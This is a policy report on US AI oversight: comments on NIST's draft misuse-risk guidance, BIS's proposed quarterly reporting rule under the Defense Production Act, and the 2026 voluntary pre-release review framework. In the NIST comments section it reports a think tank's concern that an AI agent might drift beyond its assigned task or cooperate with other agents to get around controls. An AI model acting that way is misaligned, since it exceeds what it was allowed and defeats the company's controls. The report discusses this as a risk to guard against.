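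CDT called the new draft "a marked improvement", particularly its advice for other companies. But it wanted AISI to encourage developers to consult independent experts when writing threat profiles and designing tests, include such experts in red teams, and let independent evaluators examine models before release. This would restore much of the outside scrutiny that AISI had removed. CDT accepted that some information is too sensitive to share widely, but thought developers could protect it without relying entirely on their own staff.

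CDT also wanted developers to consult social scientists. A criminologist, for example, may know more than a computer scientist about which gangs would use a model to write malicious code and how they choose their victims.

CDT asked AISI to explain the purpose of each record it recommended. AISI had said the records could be used internally or shared, but engineers and the public need different information. CDT suggested that developers consult the intended readers, because vague documents often help no one.

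AISI had told developers to protect users' privacy when monitoring for misuse. CDT's last request was that AISI recommend methods that show developers only anonymous, aggregated information about how people use a model. These methods could reveal that many users are trying to write ransomware, but they are less suited to stopping a particular gang, because the developer eventually has to identify the gang's account. AISI's suggestion of automated scanning followed by human review could identify the account, but someone would have to read some private conversations.

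The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) focus more on AI agents. The institute, a think tank, warned that when many agents interact, it becomes harder to trace a harmful outcome to the deployer's intent. It also wanted AISI to consider that a model could be an insider threat. An agent with permission to work inside a company might drift beyond its assigned task or cooperate with other agents to get around controls.

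That risk does not fit easily into guidance on deliberate misuse by people. But some of the same precautions would help, such as limiting access to model weights and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. AISI could have included the risk under security without trying to cover every form of misalignment.

The institute also proposed a new practice 6.6, under which developers would study the misuse they had caught, the misuse they had missed and why their safeguards had failed. AISI had already recommended periodic checks on detection systems, so the proposal mainly added analysing the failures and sharing the lessons. The institute also preferred a more detailed model of the AI lifecycle, with seven stages from data collection to maintenance, because it thought AISI's overlapping stages made it hard to tell when to act.

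The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) welcomes the appendix on chemical and biological misuse but proposes six changes to it:

1. Developers should measure how well each safeguard works, for example by giving groups in an uplift study versions of a model with different safeguards.
2. AISI should say more about accidents, such as a model giving a well-meaning scientist instructions that turn out to be dangerous.
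3. AISI should advise developers not to run tests that involve making dangerous, transmissible agents.
4. Developers should test whether general-purpose models help people misuse specialised biological models.
5. Organisations that share sensitive findings privately should protect them with suitable cybersecurity.
6. AISI should mention the danger of recreating extinct pathogens, to which people may have no immunity.

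The third proposal addresses a weakness in the guidance. AISI had written that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use safe substitutes, which describes a habit but does not warn against the alternative. The center feared that developers might feel pressure to confirm a worrying result with a dangerous experiment. If they did, guidance meant to prevent a biological disaster could make one slightly more likely.

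The center also wanted the guidance to cover the largest biological AI models, which it considered the greatest source of risk from newly designed pathogens. AISI had left specialised biological and chemical models out of the appendix and asked for public comments on them separately in October 2024. EBRC, which represents engineering biology researchers, also supported the draft in its *Response to RFI on NIST AISI’s Draft Document* (2025), but asked for more work on the risks of specialised design tools.

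### What happened to the draft

NIST does not appear to have finalised, withdrawn or replaced the second draft by early December 2026. In March 2026, NIST's page on the guidelines still showed the January 2025 version and the old deadline for comments. In a note added that month to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, Werner (2024) described the guidance as still an active initiative in August 2025. That may have been true, but NIST published no third draft.

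The revocation of Biden's order did not by itself prevent NIST from finishing the work, because AISI had also cited the National AI Initiative Act and an October 2024 national security memorandum, in which Biden told the institute to issue guidance on testing and managing AI risks. The delay more likely came from a change in priorities than from the editing the text still needed, which was minor. AISI had warned that some cross-references in the two appendices on particular kinds of misuse might not match the main document.

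After AISI became CAISI, its published aims were less about the decisions developers make before releasing a model. In slides from March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center: helping the American economy adopt AI, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The last two overlap with the draft's advice on security.

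NIST reports that CAISI itself also evaluated the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026, and agreed to help evaluate AI systems that federal agencies might buy. These tests can show the government what a model can do, but they do not give developers a procedure for deciding whether to release a model.

The closest thing the draft has to a successor is NIST AI 800-4, which is about monitoring AI systems after deployment and covers part of the draft's sixth objective. NIST describes it as a summary of current practices and challenges, based on workshops and a review of research.

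The further guidance expected in 2026 was mainly on cybersecurity. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that NIST expected to release its cybersecurity profile for AI that summer and was working with CAISI on sets of security measures for different kinds of AI system. These could help a hospital defend itself against a gang that uses AI, or help a developer protect its model weights, but they would not define how much a developer's model could help the gang before the risk became unacceptable.

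## Whether the Defense Production Act could support regular AI reports

In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring developers of the largest AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to it every quarter. Unlike NIST's voluntary guidance, this rule would be mandatory, so BIS needed authority from Congress. It relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but critics argued that the act did not authorise such a rule.

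### What section 705 allows

Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the act originally had seven titles, and Congress let four expire in 1953, including those that allowed the government to requisition property and set prices and wages. Of the three remaining titles, Title I lets the president require companies to put certain federal contracts ahead of other work. Title III offers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including section 705.

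Under section 705, the president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", for enforcing or administering the act. This power includes gathering information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defence. An executive order delegated the power to Commerce, which passed it to BIS.

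The act's definition of "national defense" does not mention AI, but it includes much more than the armed forces. It covers programmes for military and energy production, military or critical infrastructure assistance to other countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Congress added emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure to the definition in 1994 and 2003.

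BIS has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, describes these as studies of a single industry that end in a long written assessment. BIS did one on AI in 1994 and still carries out such surveys. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturing organisations on barriers to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). The questions BIS sent to AI developers in January 2024 also fitted this pattern, but the proposed rule did not because it had no final assessment and no end date.

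### How BIS connected AI to national defence

BIS set out its reasoning in the Federal Register, and it amounts to five steps:

1. Defence companies already use AI. It makes aircraft and missile launchers more accurate, helps radar and satellites filter out noise, and helps security software respond faster to cyberattacks.
2. Dual-use foundation models could improve these products further. Other countries are working to build such models into their own defences, so American defence companies will need them to remain competitive.
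3. The government must therefore be ready to make sure that defence companies can get models that are reliable and secure.
4. It cannot do this without knowing who is developing the models, how they perform, how developers protect them and what dangers tests have found.
5. The models will probably change many defence industries, so BIS needs an "ongoing assessment" to keep its information up to date.

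The fourth step covers several kinds of information, and some have more to do with defence production than others:

| What BIS wanted to know | What BIS would use it for | Link to defence production |
|---|---|---|
| Who is developing models, or has the hardware to do so | Deciding whether to stimulate development | Close, since ordinary surveys also ask about capacity |
| How companies train models and test their reliability | Judging whether defence companies can use them where an accident could kill someone | Close |
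| How companies protect models from cyberattacks | Judging which models are secure enough for defence products | Close |
| Whether red teams found that a model could help with biological weapons or hacking, influence events or replicate itself | Deciding whether to invest in countermeasures, and whether safeguards against theft and misuse are adequate | Looser |

The last row is closest to the safety oversight that Biden wanted. A normal survey covers what an industry can make for the military, but these questions cover what an enemy or a criminal could do with a product. BIS argued that the defence industry had to prepare for such attacks. That argument is reasonable for a model that finds software flaws, since military suppliers would need better security. But it could also justify questions about almost any danger, because some company would have to make the equipment to deal with it.

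BIS could have made a more direct argument. When it quoted the definition of national defence, it left out the part about protecting critical infrastructure. That part covers a test showing that a model could help someone attack the power grid, so the argument would not have needed to involve tanks and radar.

### The case against the rule

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. Its objection to the legal basis has four premises:

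1. The act grants emergency powers. In a statement published by Americans for Prosperity, the foundation's analyst Thomas Kimbrell had described the act as meant for "times of war or national emergency", and emergency powers as temporary.
2. AI is not an emergency.
3. Outside emergencies, the government should not use the act for purposes that have no direct connection to defence production. Earlier uses of that kind were abuses, so they cannot justify another one.
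4. The rule would create "ongoing and indefinite" duties, whereas a survey ends.

The foundation concluded that BIS was extending its oversight into areas where it lacked clear authority. Apart from the legal question, it thought the rule would discourage innovation and endanger trade secrets, and it wanted the government to collaborate with companies instead.

The third premise had been raised before. In March, Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024), in *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*, told a House subcommittee that the act lacked checks and balances and that the government had abused it, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their point about checks applies well to section 705, which leaves much to the president's discretion.

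In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) makes a similar complaint about the act in general, arguing that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general economic tool under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". But Congress expanded the definition, so this is a better argument for amending the act than for reading it narrowly.

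### Checking the arguments against the statute

Bullock replied that critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy but would find it much harder to show that it was illegal. He relied mainly on the wording of the act.

That wording supports him on the first premise, because section 705 does not require an emergency. Other parts of the act do mention emergencies. One provision lets the president skip certain notices to Congress about Title III loans during a declared national emergency, which would make little sense if the whole act applied only in emergencies. Bullock also mentions that President George H. W. Bush, after signing a renewal of the act in 1992, objected that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" in business. The objection suggests that Bush disliked the power rather than doubted that it existed.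 If the act does not require an emergency, the second premise no longer matters.

On defense production, Bullock relied on the broad definition and on earlier uses of the act. Presidents had used the act to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis and to stop Chinese companies from acquiring stakes in American semiconductor firms. The definition is good evidence for his view, but the examples are weaker because neither involved collecting information. The definition also explicitly includes energy production, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the review of foreign investments is generally considered separate from the rest of the act.

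More recently, Jeyaretnam (2026) reports in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* that Trump officially declared shortfalls in energy production a risk to national defence in October 2026. Such cases show that presidents from both parties interpret the act broadly, but not that a court would accept the same approach to AI.

Bullock conceded that regular reporting was a new use of section 705, but found nothing in the act to prevent an industry survey from continuing indefinitely. The wording of section 705 supports a stronger argument, because it mentions regulations, reports and record-keeping, all of which suit a continuing duty. The power also "includes" industry studies, which implies that the president can collect information for other purposes too. And if BIS could send one survey in January 2024, it is hard to see why it could not have sent another every three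 months.

The word "indefinite" was also slightly too strong, because a company that no longer met the rule's criteria could have stopped after filing seven quarterly reports with no changes. But it would have had to keep reporting for as long as it kept training very large models.

A better objection is that the information must help the government enforce or administer the act, and much of what officials might like to know about AI would not. Bullock pointed out that BIS's questions "may not be limited to" the topics listed in the rule. He considered this flexibility a strength, but it was also a legal weakness. Knowing how many chips a company had would plainly help BIS assess industrial capacity, but a company asked whether a chatbot favoured one political party could argue that the answer had nothing to do with priority contracts, loans or the defence industry.

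BIS described its purpose fairly narrowly, as informing decisions about the competitiveness of American industry and its ability to support the national defence. This description is closer to the statute than Bullock's paraphrase, "AI and the national defense". A court might therefore have upheld the rule but rejected questions that did not serve this purpose.

Bullock was more convincing than his critics on the four premises, but he was perhaps too confident in calling the legal criticisms unsound, since nobody had tested this use of section 705 in court. Jamie Baker, a former federal judge whose 2021 paper Bullock quotes, was more careful. Baker considered the authority in section 705 "strong" but expected its use on private AI companies to meet "challenge and controversy".

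### Who could have sued

A federal court generally hears a challenge to a rule only from someone the rule would harm, and an advocacy group that trains no AI models would have trouble meeting that condition. Bullock therefore expected that any lawsuit would have to come from a leading AI developer, and none seemed interested. Bullock found that none of the several leading developers that commented on the proposal objected in principle to mandatory, regular reports. Anthropic and OpenAI asked only for practical changes, such as less frequent reports and limits on how the government could use the information. Leading developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

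This was a good reason to think a lawsuit was unlikely, but it is irrelevant to whether the rule was legal. Bullock may also have overlooked some possible challengers. The rule would have covered anyone with a large enough computing cluster, including organisations that did not develop AI models. A developer that accepted the rule in 2024 could have changed its mind later if BIS had asked a question it considered too intrusive.

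No court ruled on the question, and BIS never finalised the rule. Bullock had expected BIS to adopt an amended version soon, but recognised that the next administration might abandon it.

### The act's renewals and the 2025 lapse

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. The recent extensions have been short:

| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
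|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Most of the act expired | None |
| November 2025 | Congress revived it | 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | Congress extended it in the annual defence law | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it in a temporary funding law | 11 December 2026 |

Section 705 expires with most of the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that stay in force without renewal, and section 705 is not one of them. During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone explained that agencies could not award new contracts with priority status, but work under existing ones could continue. The effect a lapse would have on a standing duty to report is less clear. BIS probably could not have imposed new duties during the lapse, and companies might have disputed whether they still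 owed a report that fell due then.

The latest extension of the Defense Production Act, which Trump signed on 2 September 2026 according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, expires on 11 December. Its text, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), changes only the act's expiry date, so it shows neither approval nor disapproval of AI reports.

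A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would do more. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, and in June the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment that would add it to the annual defence bill. It had no companion bill in the Senate by mid-August. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would:

- extend the act to 30 September 2031;
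- raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000;
- stop the president from using this power to obtain sensitive personal information; and
- create a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defence.

A five-year extension would give a reporting rule a much steadier basis. The larger fine would still be tiny for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The bill would also limit the president's Title I powers to declared emergencies and disasters, the kind of limit the Americans for Prosperity Foundation wanted, but it would not limit section 705 in the same way.

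The bill shows how Congress could settle whether BIS can require regular reports on AI, though it would not itself do so. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its stock. The Pentagon relied on Title III, which does not explicitly mention buying shares. The bill would set rules for such purchases, keeping the government's stake in any company below 15% and requiring reports to Congress. Lawmakers could likewise authorise AI reports and specify what BIS may ask, and Bullock thought an explicit law would be ideal.

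Without one, BIS could try again under section 705 whenever the act is in force. It would probably have to start with a new proposal, because the 2024 rule's definition of a dual-use foundation model and most of its list of information to collect came from the order that Trump revoked.

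## What developers should report, how often and how securely

The AI developers and technology trade associations that commented on BIS's proposed rule asked for fewer reports, narrower questions and better protection for their secrets, but did not object to regular reports in principle. AI safety groups wanted BIS to collect more information and to learn about dangerous results sooner.

### How the reporting process would have worked

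The rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have required a report for training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations, or for building or otherwise obtaining a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and links faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS took both computing thresholds from Biden's order but tripled the networking threshold. It also dropped the order's condition that all the machines be in one data centre, and left biological models, which had a lower threshold, to a separate survey.

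The process had five steps:

1. On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, the company emails BIS about any such activity under way or planned for the next six months.
2. BIS sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to send a revised version. BIS can repeat this step until it has everything it asked for.
4. If BIS wants something clarified, the company has 7 days to reply but can ask for more time.
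5. Once a company has nothing more to report, it confirms this every quarter for seven quarters and can then stop.

BIS's questions would cover training plans, the ownership and protection of model weights, red-team test results, and other matters of safety or national security. MIRI (2024) suggested adding computing clusters to the list, which dealt only with models.

Meeting these deadlines could take up most of a quarter. For example, a company that gives notice on 15 April and receives questions on 1 May must answer them by 31 May. If BIS finds a gap on 10 June, the company has until 24 June to fill it. If BIS asks for clarification on 1 July, the company must reply by 8 July, a week before its next notice is due.

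A company could also train a very large model between two notices. A cluster at the threshold would need about 11.6 days at full capacity to reach 10^26 operations, or 29 days at a more realistic 40%, so its owner could complete three such runs in a row in one quarter. BIS would learn of them beforehand only if the company had already planned them when it sent its last notice.

BIS had tried out its questions in the mandatory survey of January 2024, and companies that had answered it fully would have needed to report only changes. Judging from the improvements SIIA (2024) suggested, the survey seems to have asked about general performance benchmarks, tests for dangerous abilities, the role of outside evaluators, and whether companies would pause development or deployment.

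### How much work the reports would take

BIS estimated that companies would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports, and that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. For 15 companies, that averages about 333 hours each per year, or 83 per quarter. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complained in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* that this figure "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA also considered it too low.

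The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) explained that a company would need contributions from its lawyers and from the people who run its computing infrastructure, develop its models, test them and forecast customer demand. Ten people could use up 80 hours in a single working day, so the complaint is plausible. But the Chamber was wrong to call 333 hours the maximum per company, because if only five companies shared the same 5,000 hours, each would need 1,000.

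None of the three associations offered its own estimate. Even ten times BIS's figure would be less than two full-time jobs at each company, a small expense for a business that can train a model of this size. SIIA worried about start-ups, but BIS said all the companies it expected to cover were well-resourced. The stronger objection is that the reports would take up the time of specialists, including the people who test models for dangerous abilities.

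### Quarterly, half-yearly or yearly reports

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted yearly reports, while CCIA and SIIA would accept yearly or half-yearly reports. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for half-yearly reports and more time to answer questions. CCIA proposed allowing 60 days for answers and said BIS would also struggle to review so much information every quarter.

Half-yearly reports would fit the rule's six-month planning period. A notice sent on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October, when the next one would be due. With yearly notices, BIS would have no advance information about the other half of the year unless it also asked companies to plan further ahead. That would be difficult because, as MIRI noted, developers already have trouble predicting everything they will do in six months.

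MIRI thought that quarterly notices were about right and that anything less frequent than every six months would not be enough. It also wanted BIS to adjust the interval to the typical length of large training runs. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) also supported the quarterly schedule.

### Reporting dangerous results sooner

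Several safety groups worried about what might happen between reports. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, argued that a model's abilities can change in days. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and the youth organisation behind Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* had similar concerns. The groups proposed different remedies:

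| Group | What BIS would learn about | When |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Large training runs that the last notice did not mention, and other important changes of plan | Promptly, for example within one working week |
| Future of Life Institute (Chaudhry) | Dangerous abilities that nobody would reasonably have expected from the planned work | Within a week of discovery |
| Palisade Research | Major improvements with imminent implications for national defence | Within five days |
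| Encode Justice | Whatever BIS asked about a new training run or release | On request, in the two weeks before or after a large run and the two weeks before a release |

Encode Justice cited press reports that one leading developer had given its safety staff only nine days to test a new model before releasing it, and that the staff later judged the model unsafe. Under the proposed schedule, BIS might not have heard about this for two and a half months.

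The trade associations did not discuss urgent reports, but their other comments suggest an objection. SIIA warned that too much information could make the reports less useful to BIS, and because words like "major" and "unforeseen" are vague, a cautious company might report every surprising test result. BIS could have reduced this problem by requiring urgent reports only when a model reached a specified result on a particular kind of test.

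METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) recommends naming specific dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, in the regulation itself. BIS had named them only in its explanation of the rule. METR also noticed a mistake in the wording. BIS asked about measures to "improve performance" on red-team tests, but a better score on a test of help with biological weapons means that the model is more dangerous.

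METR also suggested that companies base their reported tests on relevant guidance from NIST AI 800-1, which was still a draft. This would have restored the link Biden had wanted between NIST's voluntary guidance and the mandatory reports. It would also have come close to what SIIA feared in its comments on the draft, that officials would turn immature guidance into legal requirements.

METR listed benchmarks that BIS could ask about, including a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, but expected better ones to replace them. SIIA also expected benchmarks to change, and warned that companies might game them. BIS could have accommodated both by naming the areas of danger in the rule and the particular benchmarks in its questions.

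### What counts as training, planning and possession

BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. CCIA found this unclear and wanted a list of activities that companies would not have to report. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25, neither run exceeds the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does. BIS did not explain whether companies should add the runs together.

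Companies also counted operations differently. CCIA and SIIA asked BIS to draw on principles from the Frontier Model Forum. A common method would help the government as well as companies, because two developers might otherwise report different totals for identical training runs.

Mozilla (2024) asked when a project becomes "planned". A start-up might have an idea for a huge model but no money to train it. BIS could have tied the definition to a concrete step, such as approving a budget or reserving computing power. Such a step would be easier to check than a company's intentions, although a developer that already owned a cluster could start a run without doing either.

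All three trade associations wanted to know whether a company must keep reporting a cluster after describing it once. BIS had partly answered this by saying in its explanation of the rule that companies with no changes could send a simple notice. But it did not state this clearly in the regulation, so CCIA had good reason to ask for a provision letting companies confirm that a cluster was still in operation.

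It was harder to tell who would have to report for an open-source project. Mozilla described an American programmer who contributes to a project in their free time and has no control over its plans. Because the proposed rule covered individuals as well as companies, the programmer might not know whether they had to report if the project later trained a very large model. Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) added that nobody may clearly own or possess a model that many people develop together.

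Somebody has to supply and operate the computers for a training run of 10^26 operations. BIS could have required that person or organisation to report, and exempted volunteers who only contribute code or data. It would still have needed different security questions for open-weight models, since there is little point in asking how a developer keeps published weights secret.

### Computing power or performance

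The Center for Data Innovation thought training compute was a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with a lot of computing power may be fairly harmless while a more efficient one may be dangerous. It wanted BIS to base thresholds on performance and update them as models and risks changed. It noted that NIST's draft on misuse risk already focused on what models can do.

MIRI agreed that compute was an imperfect measure. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained two years later could match one trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth as many, about 1.25 × 10^25, and its developer would not have to report it. Developers can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or letting it use more computing power when it answers.

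MIRI and Encode Justice still considered compute the best measure available. With a performance threshold alone, BIS would have learned about a dangerous model only after someone had built it.

BIS could have used both compute, to decide which companies had to give advance notice, and test results, to cover smaller models that turned out to be dangerous. But a small developer may not run the tests, and requiring every developer to run them would extend the rule to far more than 15 companies.

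Mozilla wanted BIS to review the thresholds at least every six months, and Encode Justice wanted revisions twice a year, for partly different reasons. Mozilla worried that a fixed threshold would cover a growing number of ordinary developers as computing power became cheaper. Encode Justice was more concerned about missing dangerous models that needed less computing power. Since both could happen at once, BIS might still not know after a review whether to raise or lower the threshold.

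Encode Justice also criticised the lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological data. Suppose one model's training data is 60% biological, and a second model has twice as much data, 40% of it biological. The second model has learned from a third more biological data, but the lower threshold would apply only to the first. BIS could have dealt with this in its separate survey on biological models.

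### Narrower questions or more detail

According to Bullock, OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. SIIA asked for a shorter survey limited to essential facts, with room to explain answers. For example, a company may put some safeguards in a model and others in the products built on it, and a yes-or-no answer about the model would leave out the safeguards in the products. CCIA wanted BIS to develop its standard questions through an open consultation.

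Other groups wanted to add topics:

- MIRI suggested asking about chips, power supplies, new training methods and the use of AI to speed up AI research. It also wanted to know how operators would shut down a cluster in an emergency, and cited a fire at a French data centre where cutting off the electricity took three hours.
- Palisade Research wanted companies to forecast when they or others would develop models with dangerous abilities. It also proposed a short summary that officials without technical training could understand.
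- Mozilla wanted questions about training data and tests for bias.
- Chaudhry proposed a registry of large clusters and the individual chips in them, with reports from chip makers on large purchases. Features built into the chips could later help verify where they were and how people were using them.

Many of these questions would be useful, but together they would make it harder for BIS to find the urgent information. Some also had a weaker connection to national defence, which BIS's legal authority depended on. A chip registry would be much more work than a survey of 15 companies, although it could help BIS find a developer that had failed to report.

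Chaudhry made a stronger case for more detail about red-team tests. Companies often report average results, which can hide rare but serious ones. If 49 of 50 testers get no useful help with a biological attack and the other gets a crucial missing step, the average will look reassuring. Chaudhry therefore wanted BIS to receive the raw data, any unusual results, and anonymous profiles of the testers' expertise and conflicts of interest.

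Raw test data could contain dangerous instructions, and BIS would need experts to interpret it. Chaudhry suggested that companies unable to share it should at least report the range and distribution of their results. This would have been a better requirement for all companies, with BIS asking for the underlying data only when something looked worrying. These summaries would have taken little effort to produce and would have helped BIS judge whether the testers could have found a serious problem.

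### Keeping the reports secret

Companies and safety groups agreed that the reports needed strong protection. A foreign government that obtained one could learn where a company kept its model weights and how it guarded them.

The trade associations objected to sending such information by email. SIIA warned against sending an encrypted file and its password in separate emails, because someone who broke into the inbox could get both. It preferred a website like the one the American cybersecurity agency CISA runs for software companies, and wanted BIS to store the reports on an isolated system. METR suggested keeping email but adding end-to-end encryption, with BIS publishing a key companies could use to encrypt their messages.

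BIS had required email only for the quarterly notices and confirmations. It planned to give separate instructions for the detailed answers, so it could have set up a secure website without changing much of the rule. But a notice could reveal a company's plans for its next model, which is a good reason to protect the notices too.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and CCIA also wanted BIS to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. SIIA wanted BIS to clarify whether it would. BIS had already promised to treat the reports as confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which prohibits disclosure unless the president decides that withholding the information would be contrary to the national defence. An explicit exemption would probably have changed little in law, but it might have reassured companies.

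Some commenters thought too much secrecy would be harmful. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed rules for sharing important safety and security information with other organisations. Mozilla wanted BIS to pass warnings about software flaws to AI companies and open-source developers. These proposals conflict with OpenAI's request to limit how the government used the information. Companies might also write more guarded answers if they expected others to see them.

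MIRI offered a reasonable compromise with three levels of secrecy. Details of security measures and new training methods would get the strongest protection. BIS could share test results with trusted agencies such as the AI Safety Institute, and harmless general information more widely. MIRI also argued that BIS should protect sensitive information well rather than collect too little of it.

### A channel for employees and outsiders

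Chaudhry, IAPS and Palisade Research wanted employees to be able to contact BIS directly, because a company might leave something out of its report or its managers might sincerely disagree with the researchers who ran a test. IAPS also wanted third parties to have this option, which could help outside evaluators who found a problem.

Palisade Research proposed the most detailed plan. Companies would tell their staff about the channel and confirm that non-disclosure agreements did not stop staff from using it. Ideally, staff could stay anonymous, and the rule would ban retaliation. BIS would also interview employees from several teams every quarter, choosing them from a staff list so that the company could not pick only people who agreed with it.

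The trade associations did not respond to this idea in their comments. A company could reasonably worry that an employee would misunderstand a test or reveal more trade secrets than necessary. Anonymous claims are also hard to check, and anonymity may not protect anyone in a small team. BIS could have addressed some of these problems by treating a tip as a reason to question the company, not as proof of wrongdoing. The interviews are harder to justify because they would take staff time even when nobody had raised a concern.

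### What happened to the rule

Comments closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before Trump revoked Biden's order. BIS never finalised the rule, so it did not have to say whether it would accept half-yearly reports, a secure website or a channel for employees. Companies never had to send the quarterly notices, and the January 2024 survey remained the only mandatory collection under this part of the order.

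### Voluntary access before release

The government returned to the subject on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. They would also design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. The review would give the government access up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in a leaked draft, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

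| | BIS proposal, 2024 | Framework under the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Mandatory once final | Voluntary |
| Which models | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those that qualify under a classified cyber benchmark |
| What the government gets | Notices and written answers | Access to the model |
| When | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months | Up to 30 days before release |
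| Text open to public comment | Yes, for 30 days | No |

The capability benchmark is close to what the Center for Data Innovation had wanted. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes it as a sounder basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. The benchmark measures danger more directly than training compute does, but only for cyberattacks, so a model that was much better at biology than at hacking might not qualify for review. Because the benchmark is classified, the public also cannot check whether it works.

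Officials could learn more from thirty days with a model than from a written report, and their access would cover the period before release that concerned Encode Justice. But the government might learn nothing while a company was planning or training the model. Access would come too late if thieves stole the model before the review, and would never come if the company used it only internally.

Just Security notes that the administration would have needed authority from Congress to require licences, and that the order does not invoke any. The Center for AI Policy raised partly the same problem in 2024, when it urged Congress to authorise BIS's reports explicitly.

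Companies soon had reason to doubt how voluntary the new framework was. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. The order covered even foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Export controls are separate from the voluntary framework, but other developers could see that the government was able to restrict access to a company's models.

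On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". In 2024 OpenAI had accepted the idea of mandatory reports, but answering questions about a model is a much smaller burden than delaying its general release.

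Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in June that the White House was shaping the industry case by case, without clear rules. In 2024, the trade associations had wanted the opposite, and CCIA had asked for predictable questions and time to discuss any changes.

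The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials were still withholding its details. Officials may have consulted developers privately, but the public had no text to comment on.

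*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* objects that the secrecy also keeps most staff at AI developers from learning how the system works, because they have no security clearance. An employee who suspected the company of misleading the government would have trouble finding out what it had agreed to disclose.

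## Whether cloud providers should identify foreign customers

A foreign company can train a large AI model without owning chips by renting them from an American cloud provider. Hackers also rent servers from these providers to attack other computers. In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule to address both uses. It would require American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and tell the government when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

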